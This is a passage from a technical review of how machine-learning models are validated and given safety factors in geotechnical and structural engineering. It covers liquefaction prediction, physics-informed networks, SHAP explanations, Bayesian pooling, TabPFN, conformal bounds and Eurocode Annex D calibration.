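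The unconstrained models' higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that they would do better in the next earthquake. The test sites also lay among the training sites, so a model could score higher by learning the characteristics of each neighbourhood. A fair comparison would test the constrained and unconstrained models on a different earthquake, but none of these studies did so.

Better inputs may reduce the conflict. Hsiao, Rathje and Kumar (2025), in *Investigating the Effect of CPT in Lateral Spreading Prediction Using Explainable AI*, used a neural network to compress each cone penetration profile into 20 numbers. Adding these numbers to the site data raised accuracy from 79% to 83% on about 500 test sites, a gain of only about 20 sites. Simpler summaries of the same profiles had not helped in the 2024 study. The gain suggests that soil data matter, but the team did not check whether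 the improved model's predictions were consistent with the shaking rule.

The labels are imperfect too. One site counted as a false alarm had moved 0.26 metres, just under the threshold. In another area the images showed enough movement for a "spreading" label, but the official damage records described minor liquefaction with no apparent sideways movement. A model that follows the rules may score lower because it disagrees with labels like these. The thresholds in the rules are also judgements made for Christchurch, and Kumar recommends resetting them elsewhere.

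Methods built on engineering knowledge can do badly on the same earthquake. *Evaluation of the Lateral Displacement Index Framework for Regional-scale Liquefaction Hazard Assessment* tested a widely used method that estimates sideways ground movement from cone tests. At 1,683 Christchurch soundings, only 27% of its estimates were acceptable, and the false-positive rate was 45%. These figures are not comparable with Kumar's because estimating displacement is harder than a yes-or-no classification.

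### Networks trained on equations

Sometimes engineers know the full equation that governs a problem and not just the direction of an effect. A physics-informed neural network uses that equation in training. The network takes a position and a time as inputs and outputs a quantity such as displacement. Training minimises

L = L_data + λ L_physics + λ_b L_boundary

Here L_data is the average squared error on the measurements. L_physics measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the equation at a set of chosen points, where no measurements are needed. L_boundary measures how far the output is from the known conditions at the edges and at the start. The weights λ and λ_b set the importance of each part. Because the equation is a penalty, the network can violate it slightly if that improves the fit elsewhere.

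Kumar's 2025 assessment, the source of the settlement experiment in the previous section, tested the idea on a vibration that dies away. The physics-informed network was trained on ten measurements from the first 0.36 seconds and on the equation for the vibration, applied at 30 points over the first full second. An ordinary network fitted the measurements but went wrong between them. The physics-informed network matched the exact solution over the whole second, including the part with no measurements. Beyond one second it drifted, and by two seconds it no longer reproduced the vibration at all, because the equation had constrained it only at the points where the training applied it.

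The second test was a wave travelling through a uniform material in one dimension, the basic problem in calculating how earthquake shaking rises through soil. A finite-difference solver divides space and time into small steps and calculates each step from the ones before. The solver finished in 6 milliseconds. Training the network took 582 seconds, about 96,000 times as long, and the network's final result differed from the solver's by about 3.5% of the height of the initial pulse. A new initial pulse or a different soil would require training the network again.

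Engineers often face the reverse problem of inferring the ground's properties from how it moved. Kumar tested both methods on recovering a wave speed that rose from 0.9 to 1.0 across the material. With the solver, Kumar used automatic differentiation, which calculates exactly how each input affects the result, to adjust 1,000 separate speeds until the calculated wave matched the observed one. This took seconds and gave an error of about 1%. The physics-informed network had an easier task, because Kumar specified that the speed changed linearly and only the two end values had to be found. Its root-mean-square error was 0.032, which Kumar calls reasonable, though it is slightly worse than the 0.029 from assuming a constant speed of 0.95.

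Defenders of these networks reply that analysts can avoid the failure beyond one second by applying the equation over the whole period of interest, as the researchers did for concrete age in the study described earlier. This works for problems with a known end point, but the analyst has to choose the period before training.

A one-dimensional wave is arguably the worst case for a speed comparison, since a conventional solver handles it almost instantly. *Can Physics-Informed Neural Networks beat the Finite Element Method?* (2023) found a smaller gap on a two-dimensional problem, where the finite element method, the standard tool for structural analysis, was 10 to 1,000 times faster and also more accurate. Once trained, the network gave values at new points 100 to 1,000 times faster than interpolating the finite element solution, though inefficient interpolation code may explain part of that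 difference. Speed after training is useful only if someone needs the same solution many times.

A related method, the learned operator, avoids retraining by learning from many solved cases at once. Kumar trained one on 5,000 load patterns for a beam resting on soil. Each new prediction took about 5 milliseconds, but the direct solver needed only 0.11 milliseconds, so the network could never make up the 203 seconds of training. A learned operator could save time when the alternative is a three-dimensional tunnel model that takes hours to run, and one team has used one to predict settlement in real time during tunnelling.

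The case for physics-informed networks is strongest when measurements are few, noisy and irregularly spaced, and a conventional model is awkward to build. *Continuous subsurface property retrieval from sparse radar observations* (2025) applies them to such a problem. Kumar accepts that they may help there, but recommends first trying a differentiable version of an existing solver.

### Starting from a mechanics model

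Hybrid models keep a mechanics calculation and use the learned model only for what the calculation misses. One kind predicts a correction factor for a formula. If the formula gives a beam's strength as 200 kilonewtons and similar beams have usually carried 15% more than calculated, the learned model returns 1.15 and the prediction becomes 230 kilonewtons.

Combining a tree model with an established formula can make it safer outside its data. The forest in the earlier beam example overestimated the shear stress that a 2-metre beam could carry because its prediction stayed at the 1-metre value. If the forest predicted a correction to the code formula instead, the correction would stay at its 1-metre value while the formula continued to reduce the stress with depth. The hybrid's predictions for deep beams would then depend on the formula's trend, and the forest could not correct an error in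 that trend without tests on deep beams. The pile-driving model described earlier, which kept an established simulation of the hammer blow, is another hybrid. Kumar also recommends a version in which a network learns from laboratory tests how a soil deforms, and a conventional solver uses the network while enforcing the balance of forces exactly.

The other kind of hybrid learns to imitate a mechanics model. *Mechanics-Informed Machine Learning for Geospatial Modeling of Soil Liquefaction* (Sanger, Geyin and Maurer, 2025) uses this approach to predict liquefaction in places with no soil tests. Most earlier models for such places learned from sites that had been through an earthquake, which are few and have each experienced only a handful of levels of shaking. The researchers instead collected about 37,000 cone tests and ran each through established liquefaction calculations, for shaking from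 0.05 to 2 g and magnitudes from 4.5 to 9. They fitted a two-parameter curve to the calculated damage index at each site, then trained tree models to predict the two parameters from 37 mapped variables, such as groundwater depth, distance to rivers and roughness of the terrain. Near a cone test, the model adjusts its prediction towards the result calculated from that test.

This training data avoids the Christchurch problem because every site contributes results for the whole range of shaking and the mechanics calculation determines how each site responds. The team used the Brier score to compare the models with an earlier one that a US government earthquake product is based on. The score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. On three earthquakes in California, Puerto Rico and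 Turkey, the new models scored between 0.13 and 0.18, and the earlier one scored 0.39.

That test was fairly easy in one respect, because the team assumed that randomly chosen places with no report of liquefaction had not liquefied, and many of them were probably obvious cases. On 332 documented sites from 25 earthquakes, including harder cases that had not liquefied but were close to ground that had, the new models scored about 0.23 before adjustment and the earlier one 0.30. The best adjusted version scored 0.21, only modestly better than always predicting 50%. The researchers recommend the models mainly for regional maps, since the mapped variables cannot show changes over less than about 90 metres.

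A model that imitates existing indices also copies their weaknesses. Sanger and colleagues warn that the indices they imitated can predict lateral spreading poorly because they leave out factors that control it. Their model therefore does not solve the Christchurch problem, although it has a sounder basis for predicting liquefaction itself.

### Explaining a prediction

Many researchers try to establish trust by explaining what a model has learned. The most common method in this field is SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs using a rule from game theory for sharing a payout fairly among players. It starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much each changes the prediction. Because these changes depend on the order, SHAP averages them over all orders.

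The 2024 paper by Hsiao and colleagues gives an example with a risk score from 0 to 100 and three inputs.

| Inputs revealed | Expected risk score |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Distance to river | 70 |
| Shaking | 5 |
| Groundwater depth | 20 |
| Distance and shaking | 50 |
| Distance and groundwater | 45 |
| Shaking and groundwater | 40 |
| All three | 60 |

Distance comes first in two of the six possible orders, where it raises the score from 50 to 70, a change of 20. When it comes second, it adds 45 after shaking and 25 after groundwater. In the two orders where it comes last, it raises the score from 40 to 60, again a change of 20. The average is (20 + 20 + 45 + 25 + 20 + 20)/6 = 25. The same calculation gives −10 for shaking and −5 for groundwater, and the three values add up to 10, the difference between 50 and 60.

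The researchers charted the SHAP values for every site and found that strong shaking was lowering the predicted risk. SHAP is therefore useful for finding suspicious patterns, but only if someone knows what pattern to expect.

However, SHAP describes the associations that the model has learned. If recorded shaking partly stands in for soil type, a large SHAP value for shaking may reflect the soil. Correlated inputs make this worse because they carry the same information, and SHAP can attribute their effect to any of them. Kumar's 2026 study also cites a mathematical proof that SHAP can give importance to an input that does not affect the prediction and none to one that does.

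Esteghamati and colleagues gave an early demonstration of the problem in 2024, with the 164 concrete walls. They took the forest that used only slenderness and shear stress, removed shear stress, which engineers know to be important, and added all the other inputs. The test R² fell from 0.68 to about 0.52. Keeping only the inputs that this second forest ranked as most important raised it to about 0.56, so neither adding inputs nor selecting among them made up for the loss of shear stress. An importance ranking covers only the inputs in the model, so it cannot show that an essential one is missing.

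Models that rely on different inputs can also fit the data equally well, as in the two random forests for walls described earlier, which shared only slenderness among their leading inputs. In the first, SHAP gave similar importance to the spacing of the steel ties, the spacing of the bars they hold and the length of the reinforced end zone. In the second, the leading inputs after slenderness were the ratio of the steel's breaking strength to its yield strength and the quantity of ties. An engineer who saw only one chart might change a wall's design for reasons that the other would not support. The researchers think that probably only slenderness and shear stress explain drift. This ambiguity is a general problem when inputs overlap and data are scarce.

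Kumar's verification study shows how a single explanation can reassure an engineer about a bad prediction. At a site with groundwater 5.65 metres deep, the model predicted a 91% chance of spreading. SHAP gave +1.67 to distance from the river, +0.61 to shaking, +0.52 to slope and −0.12 to groundwater. The prediction broke a rule because of the groundwater depth, yet groundwater had the smallest SHAP value. SHAP had described the model correctly, since the trees had barely used groundwater at this site. An engineer reading the chart would see three plausible reasons for the prediction and could easily miss that groundwater should have outweighed them.

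The solver can produce a stricter kind of explanation by looking for a minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. If that set did not include groundwater depth for a site predicted to spread, the engineer would know that changing the groundwater depth within the stated range could not change the prediction. This shows that the model ignores an input more clearly than a small SHAP value does, but it cannot show the effect of soil type if the data do not include it.

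## Can statistical methods make up for scarce data?

An engineer starting work at a new site may have three strength tests from it and several thousand from other sites. Three tests are too few to average out the scatter, and the others may not represent the new site because soil differs from place to place. Statistical methods can combine both sets of tests and estimate how far the result may be from the truth.

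### Borrowing from other sites

A hierarchical Bayesian model treats each site's average strength as one draw from a population of site averages. Suppose the averages of earlier clay sites in a region have a mean of 60 kPa and a standard deviation of 10 kPa. Tests within a site vary around its average with a standard deviation of 15 kPa. Three tests at a new site average 40 kPa.

The engineer now has two estimates of the new site's average. The tests give 40 kPa, with a variance of 15²/3 = 75. The region gives 60 kPa, with a variance of 10² = 100. The model weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, so the more precise one counts for more:

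weight on the site's tests = 100 / (100 + 75) = 0.57

estimate = 0.57 × 40 + 0.43 × 60 = 48.6 kPa

standard deviation = √( 1 / (1/75 + 1/100) ) = 6.5 kPa

The standard deviation would be 8.7 kPa using the three tests alone and 10 kPa using the regional data alone. Statisticians call this combination of site and regional data partial pooling, because it lies between ignoring the other sites and treating all the tests as one dataset. The weight on the site's own tests grows with their number, from 0.31 for one test to 0.82 for ten.

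The values 60, 10 and 15 are not known exactly, so a full hierarchical model estimates them from the earlier sites and includes their uncertainty in the result, usually by simulating thousands of plausible combinations. The between-site deviation matters most, but a handful of sites give only a rough idea of it. If it were 5 kPa instead of 10, the estimate would be 55 kPa, and if it were 20, 43 kPa. Full models also handle several soil properties together, so a cheap measurement such as water content helps to estimate strength.

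The benefit of pooling data varies even within one study. *Bayesian hierarchical modeling for temperature reconstruction from geothermal data* (2011) compared a pooled model with separate models for nine boreholes, whose temperatures reflect past surface temperatures. Pooling narrowed the uncertainty intervals substantially in one area but made almost no difference in another.

### Choosing similar sites

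The regional average is more useful if it comes from sites like the new one. A simple way to measure similarity is to calculate how probable the new results would be at each earlier site. Suppose the three tests gave 35, 40 and 45 kPa. Strengths average 45 kPa at site A and 75 kPa at site B, both with a standard deviation of 15 kPa. If strengths are normally distributed, the three results are about 3,000 times more probable at A than at B. Saito and colleagues cite methods that sort sites into clusters or model relationships among several soil properties at once.

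If the sites resembling A have averages centred on 45 kPa with a standard deviation of only 5 kPa, the estimate for the new site becomes 43.8 kPa, with a standard deviation of 4.3 kPa. The true uncertainty is larger if the engineer chose the sites using the same three tests, because the tests then count twice. If the results happened to be low, the engineer would pick weak sites, which would make the low strength look correct. Choosing sites by geological origin or by other properties avoids most of this problem.

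Pooling can give a poor estimate when the new site is unlike all the others. Suppose the site is an organic clay with a true average of 25 kPa, and the three tests also average 25 kPa. Pooling with the original region gives 0.57 × 25 + 0.43 × 60, or 40 kPa, which is 60% too high. The calculated standard deviation is still 6.5 kPa, because it depends only on the number of tests and the assumed deviations.

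The engineer can catch this error by checking the tests against the region before pooling. If the site belonged to the region, the average of three tests would have a mean of 60 kPa and a standard deviation of √(100 + 75), or 13.2 kPa. A result of 25 kPa is 2.6 standard deviations below the mean, and a result that low would occur by chance about four times in a thousand. The engineer should then set the regional data aside and do more tests at the site. A model can also allow for a few extreme sites by using a distribution with heavier tails, which pulls such sites less strongly towards the regional average.

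### Scatter and ignorance

The 6.5 kPa in the first example describes ignorance of the site's average strength, and testing reduces it. With 30 tests it would be 2.6 kPa. The strength of one new specimen is less certain, because it also varies around the average:

√(6.5² + 15²) = 16.4 kPa

With 30 tests this would fall only to 15.2 kPa. Aleatoric uncertainty is the scatter that more data would not remove, and epistemic uncertainty is the ignorance that more data would remove.

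Engineers can learn more about the ground by drilling more boreholes, but the design still has to allow for the soil's natural scatter. Scatter matters less for a long pile than for a small footing, because the pile draws its resistance from a large volume of clay, where strong and weak patches partly cancel out. The footing depends on the soil directly beneath it.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on what the dataset includes. Without coordinates, variation across a site looks like pure scatter, but with them a model can predict part of it from nearby measurements.

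### Gaussian processes and interval coverage

A Gaussian process is a model that makes predictions from nearby measurements and widens its error bars as they get further away. Geotechnical engineers usually call the spatial version kriging. It assumes that strengths at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution, with a correlation that falls with distance. With one measurement y, a known average μ and a standard deviation σ, the prediction at a point whose correlation with the measurement is ρ is

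prediction = μ + ρ(y − μ)

standard deviation = σ√(1 − ρ²)

Suppose the mean μ is 60 kPa, the standard deviation σ is 15 kPa, and the correlation at a distance of d metres is e^(−d/50). A sounding gives 45 kPa. Twenty metres away, the correlation is 0.67, so the prediction is 50 kPa with a standard deviation of 11 kPa. At 200 metres, the correlation is 0.02, so the prediction is 60 kPa again, with a standard deviation of 15 kPa. With many soundings, the calculation gives less weight to those that are close together, since their readings largely repeat one another. The same method works for concrete if d measures the difference between two recipes.

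These error bars depend on the assumed correlation, which is hard to estimate from sparse data. In *GeoMix*, Wakefield, Bertolacci and colleagues (2026) modelled cone resistance beneath an offshore wind farm in the Dutch North Sea. The soundings were so far apart that they barely determined how quickly the correlation fell with horizontal distance. The team therefore fixed that rate at its best estimate before running the full model.

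Analysts check error bars by holding back measurements and counting what share fall inside the predicted intervals. This share, called the coverage, should be close to 95% for 95% intervals. Wakefield and colleagues held back soundings with 2,009 readings and compared several models. Some of the models used geologists' interpretation of the seabed layers, which came mainly from seismic surveys. GeoMix, a hierarchical Bayesian model, allows for errors in this interpretation and uses a separate Gaussian process for each type of layer.

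| Model | R² | Coverage of 95% intervals | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, no layers | 0.20 | 94.9% | 20.4 |
| Linear model with layers | 0.60 | 94.3% | 17.4 |
| Gaussian process with layers | 0.63 | 72.5% | 28.6 |
| GeoMix | 0.62 | 93.4% | 15.4 |

The interval score adds the width of the intervals to a penalty for measurements outside them, so lower is better. The Gaussian process with layers had the highest R², but more than a quarter of the measurements fell outside its 95% intervals. The Gaussian process without layers predicted poorly, and its coverage was almost perfect because its intervals were wide. Coverage therefore needs to be read together with accuracy and interval width. A linear model with layers performed nearly as well as GeoMix on most measures, so much of the improvement came from the geologists' interpretation.

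### A model pre-trained on synthetic tables

Hierarchical models and Gaussian processes require someone to choose distributions and correlations, but TabPFN does not. It is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance to make predictions from any table of data. Its developers trained it on more than 100 million artificial prediction tasks, which a program generated from random cause-and-effect relationships between columns. In each task, the network learned to predict missing values in one column.

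After the network is trained on artificial tables, its weights stay fixed. To predict a soil property, the user supplies a table of known records, called the context, along with new rows that have missing values. The network compares values across rows and columns and returns a probability distribution for each missing value. In effect, it approximates a Bayesian calculation whose prior assumes that the table resembles the artificial ones.

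Saito and colleagues first tested TabPFN in geotechnical engineering in 2025, on the Japanese airport data described earlier. In one task, the model had to complete the profile of undrained shear strength with depth at five boreholes. Its RMSE was on average 20–30% lower than that of a hierarchical Bayesian model. However, the model was given some strength measurements from the same borehole, so it was only filling gaps in a partly tested borehole.

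The other task was to estimate properties that are expensive to measure and were missing from 20 records. *TabPFN Extensions for Interpretable Geotechnical Modelling* (Saito, Otake and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with more baselines. Each model had 2,766 complete records for training or context. The table gives the RMSE for each property, with the best result in bold.

| Property | Training average | Linear | Hierarchical Bayesian | Random forest | Boosted trees | TabPFN |
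|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undrained shear strength (kPa) | 24.5 | 16.2 | 9.7 | 14.6 | 16.7 | **9.3** |
| Stiffness (kPa) | 3,834 | 2,952 | 2,588 | 3,212 | **2,376** | 2,692 |
| Preconsolidation pressure (kPa) | 49.9 | 35.4 | 28.2 | 32.9 | 38.8 | **25.9** |
| Compression index | 0.332 | 0.127 | 0.128 | 0.108 | 0.123 | **0.106** |
| Coefficient of consolidation (dataset's units) | 168.7 | 119.2 | 59.3 | 46.9 | 60.9 | **34.6** |

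The preconsolidation pressure is the highest pressure the clay has carried, and the coefficient of consolidation measures how quickly it settles. TabPFN had the lowest error on four of the five properties, but it beat the hierarchical model on strength by only 0.4 kPa. With so few test records, a lead that small could easily be luck. The 2,766 records also came from the same airport, so the benchmark did not test the models on a new site.

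The two models differed much more in their uncertainty. The researchers used the predicted properties to calculate how much a 2-metre clay layer would settle under an added load, and the probability that it would settle more than 100 mm. The median reliability index was 3.39 with TabPFN and 2.22 with the hierarchical model, which correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 2,900 and 1 in 76. When strength and stiffness were both unmeasured, the hierarchical model's 90% intervals for settlement widened from about 44 mm to 97 mm, while TabPFN's stayed at 25 to 27 mm.

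Both sets of intervals contained the correct settlement in all 15 cases tested, so the tests cannot show which probability is more accurate. If the real coverage were only 82%, all 15 cases would still fall inside the intervals about one time in 20. The researchers say that these probabilities should not support design decisions until someone has checked them against independent local data.

They also measured how much TabPFN's predictions changed when they removed rows or whole boreholes from the context. These changes accounted for only a small part of the uncertainty, and a median of 91% of the variance remained within the individual predictions. The researchers warn against treating that 91% as natural scatter in the clay. All the reduced datasets came from one airport, so the experiment could not reveal uncertainty caused by a lack of data on other clays.

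Saito, Campos Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Subsurface schematisation from sparse CPT data using the tabular foundation model TabPFN*, tested the model on two Dutch sites. They gave it six cone penetration tests from a vertical section through the ground and had it predict the soil behaviour type index, which is low in sand and high in clay, at the section's other soundings. They repeated this with 1,000 random choices of soundings in each of four sections.

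TabPFN's average error was 0.278 at one site and 0.276 at the other, compared with 0.323 and 0.304 for kriging and 0.351 and 0.326 for copying the nearest sounding. At the second site, however, TabPFN fell from first to third on RMSE when the researchers scored the mean of each predicted distribution instead of its median. Still, TabPFN had no other data from either site and no training on soil, so these results are better evidence for its use on a new project than the airport benchmark. Two sites in one country are too few to show how well it would work elsewhere.

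### Synthetic and augmented data

The Dutch study also tested whether synthetic ground data could improve the model. In *GeoSyn*, Campos Montero, Smyrniou and colleagues (2025) describe a free program that generates vertical sections of ground. It draws the layer boundaries as sine or cosine curves with random heights, wavelengths and depths. It then assigns each layer a soil type and fills it with random values that can vary faster with depth than horizontally. Their published dataset has 24,000 sections, each with a known value at every point.

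That much information is never available for real ground, so synthetic sections are useful for developing and comparing methods. Campos Montero and colleagues also used them to train a program that chooses where to put the next sounding, and its choices outperformed evenly spaced soundings. Synthetic sections also make it easy to check how often a method's intervals contain the true value, because every value is known. On 4,000 synthetic sections, TabPFN's 90% intervals contained 89.2% of the values, and kriging's contained 90.8% but were much wider. The intervals of another neural network, trained specifically on such sections, contained only 13.9%. No one has yet checked TabPFN's intervals at the two real sites.

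Synthetic data contain only what the generator's author put into them. When Saito, Campos Montero and their colleagues trained TabPFN further on 16,000 of these sections, its average error fell by 22% on other synthetic sections but rose by 7% and 9% at the real sites. Real soundings differed from their neighbours two to four times as much as was typical in the synthetic ground. The researchers suggest the extra training may have fitted the model too closely to the artificial layers, though they did not establish the cause. Campos Montero and colleagues advise caution in applying models trained on synthetic data to real projects.

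Analysts can also augment a table of test results by adding slightly altered copies of real rows or by interpolating between two real rows. This can make a flexible model less likely to fit the noise in single rows. But an altered copy still reflects the testing practices and systematic offset of the laboratory that produced the original, so it adds no information about a new laboratory. Analysts also have to split the data into training and test sets before making the copies, or near-duplicates of test-set rows will leak into training.

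Data simulated from a mechanics model, like those Sanger and colleagues used for liquefaction, are more informative because the equations add knowledge that is not in the test results.

### Conformal prediction

All the intervals described so far depend on a model's assumptions. Conformal prediction instead sets the width of an interval from the errors the model makes on new cases. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes it as needing no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data. The user first chooses a failure rate, and the method then finds a margin to match. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) contrasts this with the usual order of predicting first and estimating the uncertainty afterwards.

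For concrete strength, where overprediction is the danger, the steps are:

1. Train the model and make no further changes to it.
2. Collect n calibration cases that played no part in training, and record how far the model overpredicted each one.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate δ and calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
4. Sort the overpredictions from smallest to largest and take the kth as the margin.
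5. Subtract this margin from each new prediction.

With 19 calibration cases and a failure rate of 10%, k is 18, so the margin is the second-largest overprediction. If that is 6 MPa, a predicted strength of 41 MPa becomes a lower bound of 35 MPa. This assumes that the new case is drawn in the same way as the other 19. Its error is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the margin only if it ranks in the top two, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%.

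*Releasing Low-Carbon Concrete Mixes on Model Predictions* (Upadhye, 2026) shows why an accurate model might need this kind of check. In each of 300 trials, Upadhye trained a Gaussian process on 40 laboratory mixes, then considered 63 others and picked the one with the least embodied carbon among those with a predicted probability of at least 90% of reaching 35 MPa. The model's RMSE was only 0.9 MPa, but just 72.7% of the selected mixes reached 35 MPa, compared with an average predicted probability of 98.5%.

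Across all the mixes that passed the 90% threshold, the model was much closer, predicting 99.6% against an actual 97.0%. The difference comes from selection. Low-carbon mixes tend to be weak, so when the model rates one as strong enough, it has often overestimated the strength. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it can affect any engineer who uses a model to search for the cheapest acceptable design.

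Upadhye's conformal procedure avoided the curse by testing some mixes for calibration, then choosing another at random from those within a carbon budget. It approved the mix only if the lower bound on its strength reached 35 MPa. With the failure rate set at 10%, it approved a failing mix in no more than 2% of trials at any budget, but it approved a mix in only 14.6% of cases.

The guarantee covered only laboratory strength. When Upadhye simulated delivered batches that varied by 4 MPa, the share of approved mixes that met the specification fell from 96% to 82%. Calibrating on simulated production batches restored the guarantee but made approvals even rarer. Simpler rules did better in a comparison that counted both carbon and failures. Reusing a recipe that had already passed a test was best for laboratory strength, and a fixed strength margin was best for variable batches when the penalty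 for failure was high.

### The limit set by small samples

The strictest bound that conformal prediction can give uses the largest calibration error as its margin. The new case has one chance in n + 1 of being worse than all n calibration cases, so a failure rate of δ needs

n ≥ (1 − δ)/δ

This means at least 9 calibration cases for a failure rate of 10%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 1 in 1,000. The draft Eurocode sets design resistances at about the 1-in-1,000 level. The 164 concrete walls could support a bound of 1 in 165 at best, even if all were used for calibration and none for training. An engineer can calculate a 1-in-1,000 value from 20 tests by assuming, for example, that the errors follow a normal distribution, but that value depends mostly on the assumed shape of the tail, which 20 tests are too few to check.

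Even with 999 calibration cases, the failure rate is guaranteed only on average over many possible calibration sets. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, give the distribution of coverage for a single set. With 19 cases and a target of 90%, about one calibration set in 12 has coverage below 80%. With 999 cases and a target of 99.9%, about 37% of sets fall short of the target. They propose a stricter guarantee that states how confident the user can be in one particular calibration. By their distribution, 95% confidence of reaching 99.9% coverage would take 2,995 cases.

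All these numbers assume that the new case resembles the calibration cases. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that conformal coverage is an average, so it is not guaranteed for any particular input or for cases outside the range of the calibration data. A change of laboratory alone can make coverage fall short. In the worked example on grouped validation, the error variance was 0.2 for laboratories already in the data and 0.7 for new ones. If an analyst calibrates on random rows and the errors are normally distributed, 90% intervals will cover only about 62% of results from new laboratories. A lower bound meant to be crossed by 1 result in 1,000 will be crossed by about 1 in 20.

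For a bound to hold for new laboratories, the calibration errors must come from laboratories the model has never seen, with one error chosen at random from each. The 86 alkali-activated studies could then support a bound of 1 in 87 at best, and a 1-in-1,000 bound would need 999 laboratories. For soil, the 40 clay sites of Yu and colleagues would support 1 in 41. Using tests from the new site itself removes the need to assume that it resembles the others, but three tests can support only a 1-in-4 bound. They are more useful for correcting the model's average error at that site, by partial pooling, than for bounding its extreme errors there.

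## How could a learned model be given a safety factor?

A conformal bound at the 1-in-1,000 level needs about 1,000 calibration cases, and few structural datasets are large enough to set that many aside. Code committees have long worked with fewer tests by assuming a shape for the distribution of errors and calculating a value far down its lower tail. Annex D of EN 1990 gives the Eurocode procedure for this, and researchers have begun to apply it to learned models.

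BSI's *BS EN 1990:2002+A1:2005* (2005) lets a committee derive a partial factor statistically from test data instead of calibrating it to long experience of building. Only the statistical method is available for a learned model, because there is no long experience of building with one.

### The Eurocode procedure

The analyst needs a model that predicts resistance and a set of tests to failure. The steps are:

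1. For each test, calculate the predicted resistance r_t from the specimen's measured properties and compare it with the measured resistance r_e.
2. Calculate the mean correction b = Σ(r_e·r_t) / Σ(r_t²). A b of 1.05 means that the specimens were about 5% stronger than predicted.
3. For each test, calculate the error δ = r_e / (b·r_t). The coefficient of variation of these errors, V_δ, is the scatter of the model error.
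4. Find V_rt, the scatter in the prediction when material strengths and dimensions vary as they do in real construction. A computer can estimate it by running the model on thousands of simulated members.
5. Combine the two. If both are small, V_r² = V_δ² + V_rt².
6. Calculate the design resistance r_d:

r_d = b · r_t(X_m) · exp(−3.04Q − 0.5Q²), where Q² = ln(1 + V_r²)

Here r_t(X_m) is the prediction with every input at its mean value. The procedure assumes that resistance is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed, and Q is the standard deviation of that logarithm. The term 0.5Q² accounts for the median of a log-normal distribution being slightly below its mean. The design value is 3.04 standard deviations below the median, and about one member in 850 would be weaker.

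The 3.04 is 0.8 times the target reliability index of 3.8. EN 1990 divides the target between resistance and load effect, using fixed sensitivity factors of 0.8 and 0.7, because a very weak member seldom coincides with a very high load. Replacing 3.04 with 1.64 gives the characteristic resistance, which 5% of members would fall below. The partial factor is the characteristic resistance divided by the design resistance, which equals exp(1.40Q).

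CEN, the European standards body, published a new edition of EN 1990 in March 2023 (Genorma, *EN 1990:2023*, 2023). Annex D of the new edition is titled "Design assisted by testing", according to workshop slides from JRC (2025), the European Commission's research centre. Countries are adopting the edition at different speeds. BSI will withdraw the first-generation Eurocodes in the UK on 30 March 2028. In Belgium, engineers cannot apply the new text until its national annex appears, according to the building research organisation Buildwise.

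The 2020 draft of the new edition includes conditions that matter for learned models. The tests should come from a sufficiently homogeneous population, and the result is valid only for the specifications and loads tested. Extrapolating beyond them requires further tests or a theoretical basis. Resistance models should rest on theory as well as observed behaviour, a condition that a hybrid model meets more easily than one fitted to test results alone. The annex does not cover tests on soil and rock, which come under Eurocode 7.

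The value of 3.04 applies when there are many tests. If the analyst has to estimate the scatter from the tests themselves, BSI's draft raises it to 3.44 for 30 tests, 4.51 for ten and 11.40 for four. The draft also sets a minimum of 0.10 for any scatter estimated this way. With a scatter of 0.10, the design resistance is 73% of the mean with very many tests, 63% with ten and 32% with four.

### What a wrong scatter does to the design

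This example assumes a model with no average bias, so that b is 1, and ignores variation in materials and dimensions. If the model error has a coefficient of variation of 0.08, then Q² = ln(1.0064) = 0.0064 and Q = 0.080. The multiplier is exp(−0.243 − 0.003), or 0.78. With a coefficient of variation of 0.25, Q is 0.246 and the multiplier is 0.46. For a member with a predicted resistance of 500 kilonewtons, the design resistance is 391 kilonewtons in the first case and 229 in the second.

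Suppose an engineer believes the scatter is 0.08, but it is 0.25 on new cases. The design resistance is then about 1.7 times too high, and about one member in five would be weaker than its design value, instead of one in 850. Most of them would still stand, because real loads are usually well below the design load, but much of the safety margin would be gone. The 0.10 minimum only lowers the design resistance from 391 to 367 kilonewtons, which is still 1.6 times too high.

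A random split can easily cause this kind of mistake, because the test specimens come from laboratories that are also in the training data. In the worked example on grouped validation, the typical error nearly doubled for new laboratories. The same increase would raise a scatter of 0.08 to about 0.15, where the multiplier is 0.63. An engineer who used 0.08 would therefore overstate the design resistance by about a quarter. The mean correction, b, can be wrong too. DeRousseau and colleagues' random forest, trained on laboratory concrete, overestimated the strength of site concrete, and a b calculated from laboratory tests would not account for that.

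### Learned models that researchers have calibrated

Degtyarev and Hicks carried out the whole Annex D procedure for headed studs. Olalusi and Awoyera (2021), in *Shear capacity prediction of slender reinforced concrete structures with steel fibers*, measured the model error of learned models for beams without stirrups. Lux, Sundheim and colleagues (2026), in *Application of machine learning to reduce model uncertainty*, did the same for punching shear in flat slabs. None of these studies kept whole laboratories or test series out of the training data.

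| | Studs in normal concrete | Steel-fibre beams in shear | Flat slabs in punching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 242 | 326 | 397 |
| Share held out, by individual test | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Scatter of learned models | 0.06–0.08, on all tests | 0.18–0.20 | 0.10 |
| Scatter of existing formulas | 0.12–0.17 | 0.27–0.28 | 0.17 |
| Factor for the learned model | 1.25, plus a reduction of 0–25% | None | None |

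### Headed studs

Degtyarev and Hicks compared nine algorithms, and CatBoost, a form of boosted trees, was among those that did well. In normal concrete its model error had a scatter of 0.067. Variation in materials and dimensions contributed 0.081, and the two combine to 0.105. The design resistance is then 72% of the mean and the characteristic resistance is 84%, which gives a partial factor of 1.16. Designers enter specified strengths instead of mean ones, and allowing for this raised the factor to 1.25. Eurocode 4, the code for composite steel and concrete structures, already uses 1.25 for studs, so the model needed no further reduction.

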